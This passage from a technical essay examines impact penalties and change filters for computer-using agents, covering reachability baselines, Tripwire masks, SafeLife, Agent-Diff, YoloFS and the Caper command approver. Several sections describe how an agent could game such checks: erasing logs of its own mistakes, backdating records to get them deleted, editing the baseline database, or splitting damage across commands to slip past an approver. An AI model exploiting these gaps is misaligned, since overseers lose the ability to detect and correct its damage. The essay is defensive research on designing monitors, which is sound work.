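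Without a log, the harmless command had no penalty. With the one-bit log, the harmful command's penalty is three times as large as the harmless one's, and with the fuller log it is less than 1.3 times as large. In all three machines, deleting the data makes exactly two more states unreachable than clearing the cache does. The file is still intact in those two states, which make up 2/4, 2/8 and 2/16 of all states, respectively. The rest of the penalty is for histories that can no longer happen. Once the log reads "clear", the agent can never reach a state in which the log reads "rebuild", and the formula penalizes this in the same way as the loss of a file.

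The stepwise baseline, which skips only the agent's latest action, helps with these two small logs. After the first command, the log is already set in both states being compared, so it adds nothing to later penalties. But a log that gains a line with every command, as OpenClaw's transcript does, would add to the penalty every time.

### A clock that ticks by itself

A clock looks like a worse problem because it never returns to an earlier time. Suppose we replace the four-state machine's log with a clock that starts at 0, advances by one whenever the agent acts or waits, and stops at 9. The machine then has 40 states.

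If the agent clears the cache in its first step, the clock reads 1, as it does under the do-nothing baseline, where the cache is still there. Most states reachable from the baseline are also reachable from the actual state. The agent has lost only two: the cache being present at time 1, and the file being deleted while the cache is present at time 2. It can't reach either because it would need an extra step to rebuild the cache. The penalty is 2/40, or 0.05.

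If the agent deletes the data instead, it loses one state at time 1 and two at each of the eight times from 2 to 9, for a penalty of 17/40, or 0.425. The clock has increased the number of states tenfold, but the penalties are still close to the original 0 and 0.5. The clock's small remaining effect resembles discounting, since it penalizes the time a repair takes. If the agent rebuilds the cache in its second step, the actual machine and the baseline match and the penalty falls to 0. The one-bit log would still add 1/8 at that point.

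The unreachability penalty works less well. Just after the agent clears the cache, the baseline is a machine at time 1 with its cache present. The agent can rebuild the cache, but by then it is time 2, so it cannot reach the baseline state. The penalty for the step that clears the cache is therefore 1, the same as for deleting the data.

With the starting-state baseline, nothing cancels and the agent can never return to time 0, so even doing nothing has a relative reachability penalty of 4/40 after one tick and 8/40 after two.

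Random changes can also make the do-nothing baseline fail. In their gridworlds, Krakovna and colleagues obtained the baseline from a perfect model of the environment. For a computer, the nearest equivalent is a second copy of the machine on which the agent does nothing. If a background program picks a random session identifier on each copy, a raw comparison shows a deviation even when the agent has done nothing on either machine.

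Random names also make harmless repairs look incomplete. Suppose that rebuilding the cache gives it one of a thousand names at random. Without discounting, the agent can clear and rebuild the cache until the old name comes up, so the penalty for clearing it stays at 0. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the random naming lowers the reachability of the starting state from 0.99 to about 0.05 and raises the unreachability penalty from 0.01 to 0.95. Real systems usually choose temporary names from far more than a thousand possibilities.

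### The Sushi experiment

The starting-state baseline can also lead an agent to interfere with changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld called Sushi to test for this. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after every action, and a hungry person eats the sushi when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way.

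The experiment trained agents with each combination of baseline and deviation measure. A score of 1 meant the best possible behaviour, and 0 meant interfering with the sushi. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0 because they took the dish off the belt to prevent an irreversible change that they had not caused. With either inaction baseline, every measure scored close to 1.

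The unreachability penalty avoided interference even with the starting-state baseline, but only because the starting state was unreachable whatever the agent did. The penalty stayed at 1 throughout and had no influence on the agent's choices, so it couldn't prevent damage either. Comparing raw snapshots of a computer causes the same problem, because the starting snapshot becomes unreachable as soon as the clock ticks.

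A program that writes a log is the computer equivalent of the person eating the sushi. Suppose the four-state machine also has a logger, which is either running or stopped, and a log, which is either empty or written. A running logger writes at the end of every step, and the agent can stop or restart it. The agent can reach 13 of the 16 states from the start, where the logger is running and the log is empty. If the agent does nothing, the logger writes its entry and only eight states remain reachable. If the agent stops the logger before the entry appears, 12 remain. Under the starting-state baseline, relative reachability therefore gives a penalty of 5/16 for leaving the logger alone and 1/16 for stopping it, and the difference recurs at every later step.

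Scheduled jobs create the same incentive. Gruber and Hilgert report that OpenClaw deletes its own log files once they are more than 24 hours old. With raw snapshots and a starting-state baseline, an agent would lower its penalty by blocking that clean-up, or by cancelling a nightly job that overwrites the oldest backup. Either action would do more harm than anything the penalty was meant to prevent on an ordinary day.

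The do-nothing baseline removes the reward for stopping the logger, since the log entry then appears in the baseline too. But undiscounted relative reachability does not penalize stopping the logger, because the agent could always restart it. The penalty would therefore not discourage an agent that had some other reason to stop the logger.

### Why a lower weight does not help

Reducing β, the weight of the penalty relative to the task reward, does not always help when incidental change inflates the penalty. It could not have worked in the Sushi world, where both routes earned the same reward in the same number of steps, so any weight above zero favoured interference. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty and kept the one that gave the best behaviour, but relative reachability with the starting-state baseline still scored 0.

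When the harmful command earns more reward than the harmless one, lowering the weight reduces the penalty for damage as well as for incidental change. The agent in the earlier example had one step to free disk space, and earned 1 for clearing the cache, 1.2 for deleting the data file and nothing for waiting. A weight is good if it leads the agent to clear the cache. With relative reachability and the do-nothing baseline, the range of good weights depends on what else the state description includes.

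| Description of the machine | Penalty for clearing | Penalty for deleting | Weights at which the agent clears the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| File and cache only | 0 | 1/2 | Anything above 0.4 |
| With the clock | 2/40 | 17/40 | About 0.53 to 20 |
| With the one-bit log | 1/8 | 3/8 | 0.8 to 8 |
| With the log of the first command | 7/16 | 9/16 | 1.6 to about 2.3 |

The agent deletes the file at weights below each range and does nothing at weights above it, if the range has an upper limit. With the unreachability penalty and either log, no weight makes the agent choose clearing, because both commands have a penalty of 1 and deleting always scores 0.2 higher. The agent deletes the file at any weight below 1.2 and does nothing at any weight above that.

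A narrow range of weights is also easy to miss. The weights that Krakovna and colleagues tried included 1 and 3 but nothing in between. On the machine that logs the first command, an agent with a weight of 3 would do nothing and an agent with a weight of 1 would delete the file. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans make the general point in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that when ordinary actions have large and unpredictable effects, a high weight makes the agent inactive and a low one lets damage through. If a designer lowers the weight in fixed steps, the agent may go straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

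Another option is to keep the weight unchanged and subtract a fixed allowance for incidental change. This works on the small machine, because clearing the cache always incurs a penalty of 7/16 and the designer can deduct that amount. On a real machine, the amount of incidental change varies. In Livelsberger's five nearly identical rounds, the number of changed sectors ranged from 12,501 to 14,827, a difference of about 1.2 MB. If a penalty measured the size of the state diff and allowed for the largest of these rounds, an agent could destroy a megabyte of someone's documents in a round like the smallest and incur no penalty.

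## How can incidental change be filtered out without hiding damage?

A designer can filter out incidental change before comparing states, whereas adjusting the penalty's weight or subtracting an allowance leaves that change in the comparison. A filter is a state representation that gives two full states the same description if they differ only in ways the designer has decided to ignore. On the machine with the one-bit log, a filter that drops the log reduces the eight states back to four, and the relative reachability penalties return to 0 for clearing the cache and 0.5 for deleting the data.

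Under the same definition, an agent receives no penalty for moving between two states with the same description, so it can do damage without penalty wherever the filter ignores change. If the filter drops logs and caches, for example, the agent could erase a log of its own mistakes or fill a cache with wrong data, and neither would be penalized. Engineers have built filters from masks, control runs, typed records and traces of what each command does, and each can miss damage in different places.

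### Masks

A mask is a rule that tells a comparison which attributes or locations to ignore. Masks have a long history in file-integrity checkers, programs that warn administrators when someone has altered a system's files. Kim and Spafford (1993), in *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire*, describe a checker that they released in November 1992 after repeated break-ins over the internet. It works in three steps:

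1. The administrator writes a policy that pairs each file or folder with a list of attributes to check.
2. Tripwire reads those attributes and stores them in a database. To detect changes in content without keeping a copy, it stores a hash, a short number calculated from the whole file.
3. On later runs, it reads the attributes again and reports any that no longer match.

Most files on a working system ought to change, and Kim and Spafford worried that a report of thousands of new access times would hide the one dangerous change of ownership. They considered applying a single filter to the finished report, but doubted that general rules could remove the noise and keep the interesting events. For example, new access times are nearly always noise, but if an administrator plants a decoy file that nobody has a reason to open, a new access time on that file means someone is snooping. A mask set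 for each path can check access times on the decoy and ignore them elsewhere.

The manual for Tripwire's policy file distributed by Debian lists 18 attributes. Tripwire ignores any attribute that a rule doesn't include. The manual also defines several ready-made masks and "stop points" that skip a location altogether.

| Rule | Intended for | What Tripwire checks | Damage it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
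| ReadOnly | Files that should stay fixed, such as programs | Permissions, owner, size, modification time and two hashes, among others | Someone reading a secret in the file |
| Growing | Files that should only get longer, such as logs | Permissions, owner and whether the file has shrunk, but no hashes | Rewriting old entries without shortening the file |
| Dynamic | Users' folders | Permissions and owner, but neither size nor hashes | Overwriting or emptying a file in place |
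| IgnoreAll | Files whose presence is all that matters | Whether the file exists | Anything short of deletion |
| Stop point | Locations to skip | Nothing | Everything, including deletion |

The Dynamic mask would be a poor choice for a penalty, although it is meant for people's own folders. Overwriting was the most common kind of harm in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, but an agent that replaces an essay with a placeholder in the same file changes nothing that this mask checks. The mask also checks the file's internal number on the disk. Some editors save by creating a new file and giving it the old name, so Tripwire would report an ordinary save as a change.

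Even a hash can miss a change, because many different files share each value. Kim and Spafford calculated hashes for 254,686 files and found 24,375 collisions with a 16-bit checksum and none with 128-bit hashes. On a workstation of the time, it took 0.42 seconds to find a replacement login program with the same length and 16-bit hash as the original. Accidental collisions matter little for a penalty, but an agent that learns to lower its penalty is searching for changes that the description doesn't register, so the hash should be long enough to make that search hopeless.

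The stored database needs protection too, since an agent that can edit it can make any damage look like the original state. Kim and Spafford recommend keeping it on read-only media. AIDE, another integrity checker, can include checksums of its own database files in its reports, which lets an administrator notice a substituted database. Even without tampering, damage can become part of the baseline. According to the Tripwire manual, an administrator who creates a new policy from scratch has to rebuild the database, and the new baseline then includes any damage since the last check. A designer who revises a mask while an agent is working would likewise add any unchecked damage to the baseline.

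### Ignoring kinds of change instead of places

One reply to the blind-spot objection is that a filter should ignore kinds of change rather than whole locations. In Tripwire, a stop point ignores a log completely, while the Growing mask ignores additions to the log but still reports any shrinkage.

Suppose the four-state machine also has a log, and every command adds a line to it. A fourth command, "erase log", permanently removes all entries from before the agent started. One filter ignores the whole log. Another ignores only added lines, so its description of the state includes whether the old entries are still there.

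| Filter | Descriptions | Penalty for clearing the cache | Penalty for deleting the data | Penalty for erasing the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the log | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ignores additions to the log | 8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the second filter, erasing the log makes four of the eight descriptions unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Routine log lines still add no penalty.

The first filter also steers the agent towards the damage that the filter hides. Suppose again that the agent has one step to free disk space, and gets a reward of 1 for clearing the cache, 1.2 for deleting the data and 1.1 for erasing the log. If the filter ignores the log, the agent deletes the data at penalty weights below 0.2 and erases the log at weights above 0.2, so it never clears the cache. If the filter ignores only additions, the agent clears the cache at any weight above 0.4.

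So the reply works here, provided that the rule separates additions from other changes. Tripwire's Growing mask does so only roughly, because it turns off every content hash. An agent could replace the old entries with longer false ones and the log would still appear to have grown. A stricter rule would store the log's length, n bytes, and a hash of its contents. A later check would hash only the first n bytes of the new log, which would detect any change to the old entries while letting additions pass. Many systems regularly rename a full log and start an empty one, so the check would have to follow the old entries to the renamed file. Additions would still go unpenalized, so an agent could add false entries or fill the disk with them.

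Rules can be even finer, matching text within a file. *Limit the Scope of Git Diff* (2025), a blog post, describes a tool that rewrites a timestamp and a version number throughout a set of configuration files. Git's `-I` option ignores changes that match a text pattern, so two patterns remove this noise and leave other changes to the same files visible. The timestamp pattern is fairly safe, but the version pattern is less safe because a similar line in another project might specify which release of a library to install. A change back to an insecure release would then go unreported.

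### Control runs

Writing a mask requires knowing in advance what varies, but control runs can measure this. The designer copies the machine several times, lets the copies run without the agent, and records how they differ. A difference between the agent's machine and the copies then counts only if it exceeds the differences among the copies.

*SafeLife 1.0* works this out in detail for its version of the Game of Life. Some levels contain "spawners", which create living cells at random, so two runs without the agent can end differently. The measure has four steps:

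1. Run the level without the agent for as long as the agent's episode lasted, then record the next 1,000 states.
2. Record 1,000 states after the end of the agent's own episode.
3. For each type of cell and each square, calculate the share of the recorded states in which that square holds that type. This gives two maps of densities, one with the agent and one without.
4. Calculate the earth-mover distance between the two maps.

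If D is a set of recorded states, the density of cell type α at square x is

ρ_α(x; D) = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[s(x) = α]

where the sum runs over the states s in D, and the bracket is 1 when square x holds type α in state s and 0 otherwise. The earth-mover distance treats density as soil and finds the least work needed to reshape one map into the other. Moving one unit by k squares, counted horizontally and vertically, costs tanh(k/5), which is about 0.20 for one square and 0.76 for five, and never exceeds 1. Adding or removing a unit costs 1. Nudging an object therefore counts for little, while destroying it counts as much as moving it very far away.

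In a level without randomness, the distance between two idle runs is 0. In a random level, it is roughly 10% of the average number of stochastic cells, because 1,000 states give only an estimate of each density. With 50 such cells, this noise is about 5 units, as much as destroying five permanent objects would add, so smaller damage is hard to detect. The noise is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded states, so reducing it from 10% to 1% would take 100,000 states.

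Comparing distributions is still much better than ignoring every location that varies. A log varies in every idle run, so the simpler rule would miss its erasure. Comparing log lengths would catch this, since no idle run ends with an empty log. Likewise, if an agent permanently shut off a spawner, the density around it would fall and the distance between the distributions would rise.

However, averages for separate locations can also hide damage. Suppose a backup job keeps two copies and overwrites one while the other stays complete. If an agent changes the schedule so that the job overwrites both at once, each copy is complete for the same share of the time as before, but at some moments there is no complete copy. A measure like SafeLife's would give a distance of 0 because it compares each location separately.

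A computer is also harder to sample. SafeLife takes its 1,000 states from a single run, which assumes that successive states of one run are as varied as the states of many runs. This holds when patterns settle down or keep regrowing, but a computer's clock and logs never return to earlier values, so the designer would need to run many separate copies of the computer. Rare events are also easy to miss. If a background event occurs in 1% of idle runs, there is a 37% chance that it appears in none of 100 runs, and the agent will then be penalized when it happens.

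Idle runs also can't be used to identify incidental changes triggered by commands, so the control copies have to run harmless commands. The choice of commands then affects which changes the filter masks. If they include package installations, the filter will treat changes to shared program folders as normal, and an agent that breaks something there may go unpenalised.

Researchers have so far used control runs mainly for scoring. *SafeLife 1.0* recommends its measure for testing agents, not training them, and warns that reachability penalties are especially difficult in random levels, where nearly every state an agent visits is unique. A reachability penalty needs a coarser description that merges those states.

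### Typed records

A file comparison can show that a calendar's database has changed, but not that someone has moved a meeting. If the designer knows the structure of the data, the filter can work with meetings, messages and users directly. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) does this to score agents on 224 office tasks. It replicates four online services (Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar) and stores all of each replica's data as rows in database tables.

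Agent-Diff copies all the tables before and after the agent works. It matches rows by their primary key, a permanent identifier, and sorts the differences into three groups:

- inserted rows, which exist only afterwards;
- deleted rows, which existed only before;
- updated rows, which have the same key but at least one different value.

Each task comes with a list of required changes. For example, one task asks the agent to delete a misfiled copy of a document and tag the correct copy, so its list has one deletion and one update. Each task also has a list of ignored fields, such as `updated_at`, which the software rewrites whenever anything in the row changes. People reviewed these lists by hand. Every difference must either match a required change or involve only ignored fields. A single unexplained difference reduces the task's score to zero, even if the agent meets eight of ten requirements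 and its only error is an unexpected deletion.

Pysklo and colleagues contrast this with benchmarks that check only for the desired result. They say τ-bench, which simulates customer service for shops and airlines, compares the database with an annotated goal but doesn't check whether unrelated data has changed. An agent could pass such a check by changing the right customer's booking, even if it also canceled another customer's flight.

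The ignore lists are a good example of filtering by kind of change. Ignoring `updated_at` leaves the rest of the row under inspection, so the penalty still covers changes to the meeting itself. But if a clean-up job deletes records that nobody has updated for 90 days, an agent can get a record deleted by setting `updated_at` back a year, without changing any field that the filter checks. A difference is safe to ignore only if nothing the description keeps will ever depend on it. That depends on the rest of the system as much as on the field, so a rule that is safe on one machine can be unsafe on another.

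The replicas also don't model notifications, analytics or caching, because these are invisible to the agent and irrelevant to its score. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but notifications are among the hardest effects to reverse. An agent might create an event with 200 guests and then delete it. If the deletion removes the row completely, the tables before and after are identical, though on the real service the guests may already have received invitations. Comparing only the first and last states misses anything in between that leaves no trace in the last state, however well the designer has chosen the types.

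Agent-Diff's rule is also a ban, not a graded penalty, so a stray label counts as much as a deleted calendar. A reachability penalty could use the same records and distinguish the two cases, because the agent can remove a label it has added, while a deleted calendar may be impossible to restore.

### Summaries of file changes

Most of a computer's files have no such table structure. For these, the YoloFS file system offers a simpler record. After each command, it lists the files that the command created, deleted, modified or renamed. The list gives net changes, so it omits a temporary file that a command creates and then deletes. It also includes changes to logs, and an illustration of the review screen shows a deleted audit log alongside a login key that an attacker has added.

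Zhong and colleagues tested whether such a list is enough for an agent to notice damage. They wrote 11 projects, each 10 to 41 lines of code, in which a routine command also destroys something. For example, a linter, which should only check code for mistakes, deletes source files. The harmful part was in a readable script in three projects, in a build file that called another script in three, in a longer chain of scripts in two, and in a compiled program without source code in three. The agent was Claude Code, and nobody told it to look for damage.

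With the summaries, the agent undid the damage in eight of the 11 tasks. After the linter ran, the agent remarked that deleting files was unusual for a linter and went back to the previous snapshot. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in the remaining one.

In the three remaining tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. A deployment script copied the source folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took for normal deployment. An installer and a configuration tool overwrote settings files, and the agent considered the new contents appropriate. In each case the agent misjudged what the task required, and the filter had not hidden anything. The user could still reject the changes, because YoloFS had not yet applied them to the real files.

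The projects were so small that a deleted file stood out. In a large project, a build can rewrite thousands of files, and a missing document would be one line in a very long list of changes, a problem Kim and Spafford described in 1993.

### Traced effects

A list of changed files also omits everything a command does without changing a file. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that records these actions as well. It decides whether a coding agent may keep the results of a shell command, and it decides after running the command:

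1. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container and turns off network access.
2. It runs the command once and records its system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start a process or connect to a server.
3. It reduces this trace to a short report of effects.
4. A language model, the approver, reads the report along with the user's request and the conversation so far, and either allows or blocks the command.
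5. If the approver allows it, the container keeps its new state and the agent receives the command's output. Otherwise Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

The filtering happens in the third step and begins with a small control run. When the container starts, Caper records the accesses that the shell, the program loader and the tracing tool make by themselves. It later subtracts these from each trace by count. If the shell normally opens a file twice and the trace contains three openings, one remains, whereas ignoring the file altogether would have hidden it.

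From the rest, Caper keeps lasting file changes, attempted network connections, and output that the agent would see. For small text files, the report includes the changed lines. It also lists reads of passwords, keys and other protected files, even if nothing else happened. Each entry names the responsible process. If the recorded action could have sent data out, the entry also lists the files that the process had read beforehand. The median report is 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the median trace.

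In one recorded case, an agent ran a project's dependency-checking script. The trace was 165 KB and the report 3.4 KB. No file had changed, so a state diff would have been empty. But the script had read a credentials file and tried to contact outside servers, and the approver blocked it.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two benchmarks. SABER has 682 shell tasks in which a normal request can lead to harm, such as a leaked password or deleted data. YoloFS-Ext extends the 11-task test to 102 dangerous tasks, each with a safe twin that uses the same request and command but a harmless tool. The table gives the share of tasks that ended in harm and the share of safe twins in which the system blocked the command at least once.

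| System | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Five approvers that don't observe effects | 14.8–18.8% | 62.7–94.1% | 0–15.7% |
| YoloFS summaries, with the agent deciding what to undo | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

YoloFS did worse here than in its original test, though the agent was a different model. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. On SABER, YoloFS was no better than having no approval, partly because undoing file changes can't take back a password the agent has already sent.

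Caper's results are strong, but they only partly test the blind-spot objection. In YoloFS-Ext, the file that the tool destroys is always source code, configuration, documentation, data, a test fixture or a README. No task erases a log or corrupts a cache, and the scoring exempts build products that the project can regenerate, so an agent could damage all the project's caches without raising the 7.8% figure.

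Wu and colleagues point out that neither benchmark includes an attacker who knows how Caper works. Such an attacker could split the damage among several innocent-looking commands or delay it until after the approval. An agent trained against a penalty might find the same gaps by trial and error, since exploiting any of them would raise its reward. The low rates of harm therefore support using traces to find out what a command did, but they are much weaker evidence of how well the filter would hold up under training.

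### Command text, predicted effects and observed effects

To find out which information mattered, Wu and colleagues gave the same approver different parts of it on YoloFS-Ext.

| What the approver sees | Harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
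| Full conversation and observed effects, without changed lines | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

The text of a command can't distinguish a dangerous task from its harmless counterpart, because the text is the same in both. When shown more of the conversation, the approver blocked more commands in both kinds of task.

To predict a command's effects, a model read the command and the files it referred to, up to three levels deep. This prevented about as much harm as observation did (the gap between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks). But the approver still blocked most of the safe twins, including every twin whose tool was a compiled program, which the model couldn't read. A penalty based on uncertain predictions would similarly apply to harmless commands.

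Observing the machine after a command establishes its current state, but a reachability penalty also depends on what the agent could do next. For example, observing that a file is gone doesn't show whether the agent could restore it. To determine that, a designer would still need a model of the available commands or a copy of the machine on which to try a repair.

Removing the changed lines from the report tests a mask that keeps file names and sizes but ignores contents. Harm rose from three cases to ten in tasks that overwrite a file, but barely changed, from five to four, in tasks that delete one. Deletions are visible in any list of files, whereas an overwritten file shows only a new size, as many properly edited files do. This is direct evidence that ignoring a kind of change can hide damage, just as ignoring a location can. The category "contents changed" is too broad to ignore because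 it includes both edits and ruined files.

In the last row, the approver did better when it saw less. The full conversation may have made some harmful changes look like part of the job, as in the three YoloFS tasks where the agent accepted the damage. The benchmark also favours an approver that ignores the request, because the hidden harm never touches a file that the request names. In ordinary work, a user may well want a file deleted, and an approver can't tell that from the effects alone.

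### Corrupted caches

Rules that filter changes by kind are hardest to apply to caches. In a log, additions are routine and removals do the damage. Deleting a cache is harmless while its source exists, but wrong contents can do damage. If an agent alters the compiled copy of a script, for example, the computer may run code that doesn't match the script. An ordinary rebuild also changes the cache's contents, size and timestamps, so a change in any of these doesn't distinguish a rebuild from corruption.

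The four-state machine shows when this matters for the penalty. Suppose the cache can be correct, corrupted or absent, which makes six states, and the agent has a command that writes a corrupted cache at any time. While the data file exists, corrupting the cache has an undiscounted relative reachability penalty of 0, because the agent can clear the cache and rebuild it. A filter that ignores the cache's contents gives the same result. Once the agent has deleted the data file, corrupting the cache raises the penalty from 3/6 to 4/6, but with the filter it stays at 0.5. The filter hides the loss only when the cache holds the last good copy.

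The penalty itself can still miss delayed damage. Another program may read the corrupted cache tonight and write wrong results into the data file. Reachability assumes that the agent acts as well as possible, so the penalty is 0, with or without the filter, as long as the agent could still clear the cache in time. If the agent's session ends before the other program runs, the penalty never includes the damage. Caper's approver has instructions to look for effects that a command sets up for a later build or startup, which requires a judgement that isn't part of the reachability formula.

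The designer can delete the ignored caches and temporary files when the agent finishes, so that nothing it left there can affect later work. The only drawback is the time needed to rebuild them, but the designer must first make sure that their sources still exist, or the clean-up would destroy the last copy. This is simpler than checking a cache by rebuilding it on a copy of the machine and comparing the two. Repeated builds seldom match exactly, as Solarin found, so that comparison would need its own filter.

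Deleting won't work for logs, because nobody can rebuild the old entries. The designer can instead send each new entry to a second machine that the agent can't write to. If the agent erases the local log, the owner still has the record, so a filter can ignore the local copy without hiding a permanent loss.

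## When does a restored system count as the same state?

Reachability depends on whether the agent can return to a state, so the designer has to decide what counts as returning to it. Suppose an agent deletes a report and restores it from a backup. The text is the same, but the file has a new internal number on the disk and a new record of when it last changed. The undiscounted unreachability penalty for this ordinary repair is 1 if those differences count and 0 if they don't.

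A mask can remove differences that don't matter to anyone. Repairs are harder to judge because they often leave differences that somebody might care about, such as a new password for the same account.

### Four standards

A designer could use any of four standards:

- **Identical bits:** every stored byte matches, including timestamps and identifiers.
- **Identical content:** the information matches once the comparison leaves out timestamps, ordering and other details of storage.
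- **Identical behaviour:** the system responds in the same way to whatever people and programs do next.
- **Identical knowledge held by others:** nobody outside the machine knows anything they didn't know before, apart from routine records such as a server's log of a new connection. Without that exception, any contact with a server would be irreversible.

The knowledge standard concerns other people and their computers, so a designer would use it alongside one of the other three. The table applies each standard to six cases. "Yes" means the agent can return to the earlier state.

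| Case | Identical bits | Identical content | Identical behaviour | Identical knowledge held by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File restored from a backup | No | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Process restarted | No | Yes, except unsaved work | Yes, except unsaved work | Yes |
| Cache rebuilt from its source | Sometimes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Credential revoked and replaced | No | No | Yes, once every program has the new one | Yes |
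| Secret leaked, with the file untouched | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Remote document deleted and recreated under a new identifier | No | Yes | Not for people with the old link | Yes, unless the service sent notifications |

Comparing content instead of bits makes the restored file, the restarted process and the recreated document count as reversible. The replaced credential counts as reversible only under the behaviour standard, because its content is the string of characters, and the new string is different. The leaked secret counts as irreversible only under the knowledge standard. A designer who compares every bit to be safe will therefore penalise harmless repairs and miss the leak.

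Restoring a file's content doesn't guarantee that the system will behave as it did before. Make, a common tool for compiling programs, uses modification times to decide what to recompile. If an agent restores an old source file with its old timestamp, Make may not recompile it in the next build.

Whether recreating a deleted document restores the same state depends on whether anything still uses the old identifier. Agent-Diff, which matches database rows by their permanent key, would report a recreated calendar event as one deletion and one insertion. That is right if colleagues have saved links to the original event, but too strict if nothing refers to the original.

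### Secrets that others have learned

Zhong and colleagues describe how a leak can happen without any suspicious command. An agent builds a project that includes a malicious component, and the component's build script reads the user's login key. If the script sends the key to an attacker, no later command can undo the disclosure. In 8% of the reports where the user's awareness was known, the user never noticed the harm. These cases typically involved credential theft.

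The owner can replace a stolen key, so the penalty for leaking it depends on which fact the representation records. Suppose it records only whether a stranger holds a working key. If the agent can replace the key, it can return to "no", and the undiscounted relative reachability penalty for the leak is 0. If the representation instead records whether a stranger has ever learned a secret, the agent can never return to "no". It has lost access to one of the two represented states, so the penalty is 0.5.

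If a stolen key was replaced before anyone used it, the representation can reasonably record whether the old key still works. Medical records and private letters can't be replaced this way, so the representation should record that they were disclosed. It should also record the disclosure of anything an attacker copied while a stolen key still worked.

### Rebuilding derived data

For derived data, software distributors have measured how often a rebuild produces bit-for-bit identical files. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) gives the usual definition, under which a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies of the specified files. The distributor decides which files and which features of the environment count, so even this strict standard involves a choice of what to compare.

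Many differences come from packaging. Reproducible Builds, a project that helps software distributors remove such differences, explains in its guide *Archive metadata* that most archive formats record modification times and list files in whatever order the file system returns them. They may also record the builder's account name and permissions. The guide recommends setting fixed times, sorting file names the same way whatever the computer's language, and recording the owner as user 0.

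Programs can also write the date into their own files. The timestamp specification from Reproducible Builds (2015) defines a shared variable, normally set to the time when the source last changed, which build tools must use instead of the current date. Tools can also "clamp" file times by changing any later time to this value and leaving earlier ones alone.

A state representation could use a similar cutoff. It would ignore a new timestamp that falls between the start of the agent's work and the present, and report any other new timestamp. This would reveal an agent setting a record's date back a year, which a rule that ignores `updated_at` altogether would miss.

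The largest measurement is in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025), which ran 709,816 builds from 17 snapshots of the Nix package collection, dated 2017 to 2023, and compared the results with the originals. In every snapshot, more than 99% of packages built successfully. The share that matched bit for bit ranged from 69% to 91%, apart from a drop in June 2020, when an update to one Python tool changed how that tool compiled files. Only 6% of Python packages matched in that snapshot, although they still built. A penalty that required a bit-for-bit match would have treated nearly all of them as impossible to recover.

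Malka and colleagues also searched the mismatched packages for four common causes. They found embedded dates in 14.8%, environment variables in 2.2%, random build identifiers in 2.2% and operating-system details in 1.3%. Together these explained differences in only 19.7% of the packages. Nix already sets the shared timestamp variable, which may be why dates account for so few of the remaining differences.

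Debian has higher rates. In May 2026, Levsen reported that rebuilds matched for 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PC processors in Debian's next release, and for 98.3% of the packages that work on any processor. That month, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that new packages must be reproducible to enter the release, with exceptions on request.

These figures come from repeating the original build with its recorded environment. Debian also has a stress test that varies the build conditions, in which Reproducible Builds counts 95.4% of packages as reproducible. In *Re: bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) argues that repeating the original build is what matters to users, because it checks the programs they run. Repeating the original build is also the better guide for a penalty, if the agent can recreate the recorded environment.

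Missing dependencies can matter more than small differences in the rebuilt program. Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises a study that retried builds of 18,904 app versions from F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps. All of these versions had previously matched bit for bit. In the retry, 83% still built, and 94% of those still matched. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the failures. The Nix experiment largely avoided this problem by taking each build environment from an online store of saved packages. An agent that deletes a compiled program may therefore be unable to rebuild it, even if it built the program easily a year ago.

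Malka and colleagues suggest that their high reproducibility rates may make looser standards unnecessary. That is reasonable for checking one package, but a state contains all the packages on a machine. Levsen describes one Debian system on which 60 of 2,268 packages were not reproducible. Although 97.35% of the packages were reproducible, an agent that had to rebuild them all from source would probably fail to recreate the machine bit for bit. The unreachability penalty would then be 1, unless the agent could download the original packages instead.

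### Restoring a running program

Restarting a program clears its memory, so unsaved work is lost. CRIU can save that work in a checkpoint and later resume the program from there. Killing a program is therefore reversible if the agent can restore it from a usable checkpoint. The state representation has to include the checkpoint so that the penalty counts the loss if an agent deletes it.

CRIU saves a program that has an open connection to an outside server only if the user tells it to, and the checkpoint covers only the program's end of the connection. Each end keeps track of what it has sent and received. If the server continues after the checkpoint or closes the connection, its records no longer match the restored program's, and the program usually has to reconnect.

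If the server's memory has changed, the earlier state is unreachable under the bit standard, even if every local byte matches. Under the behaviour standard, the result depends on what the program was doing. A music player can reconnect and continue playing. A program restored to a moment just before it sent a payment may send the payment again, because it has no record of the first one.

### Agents that undo their own edits

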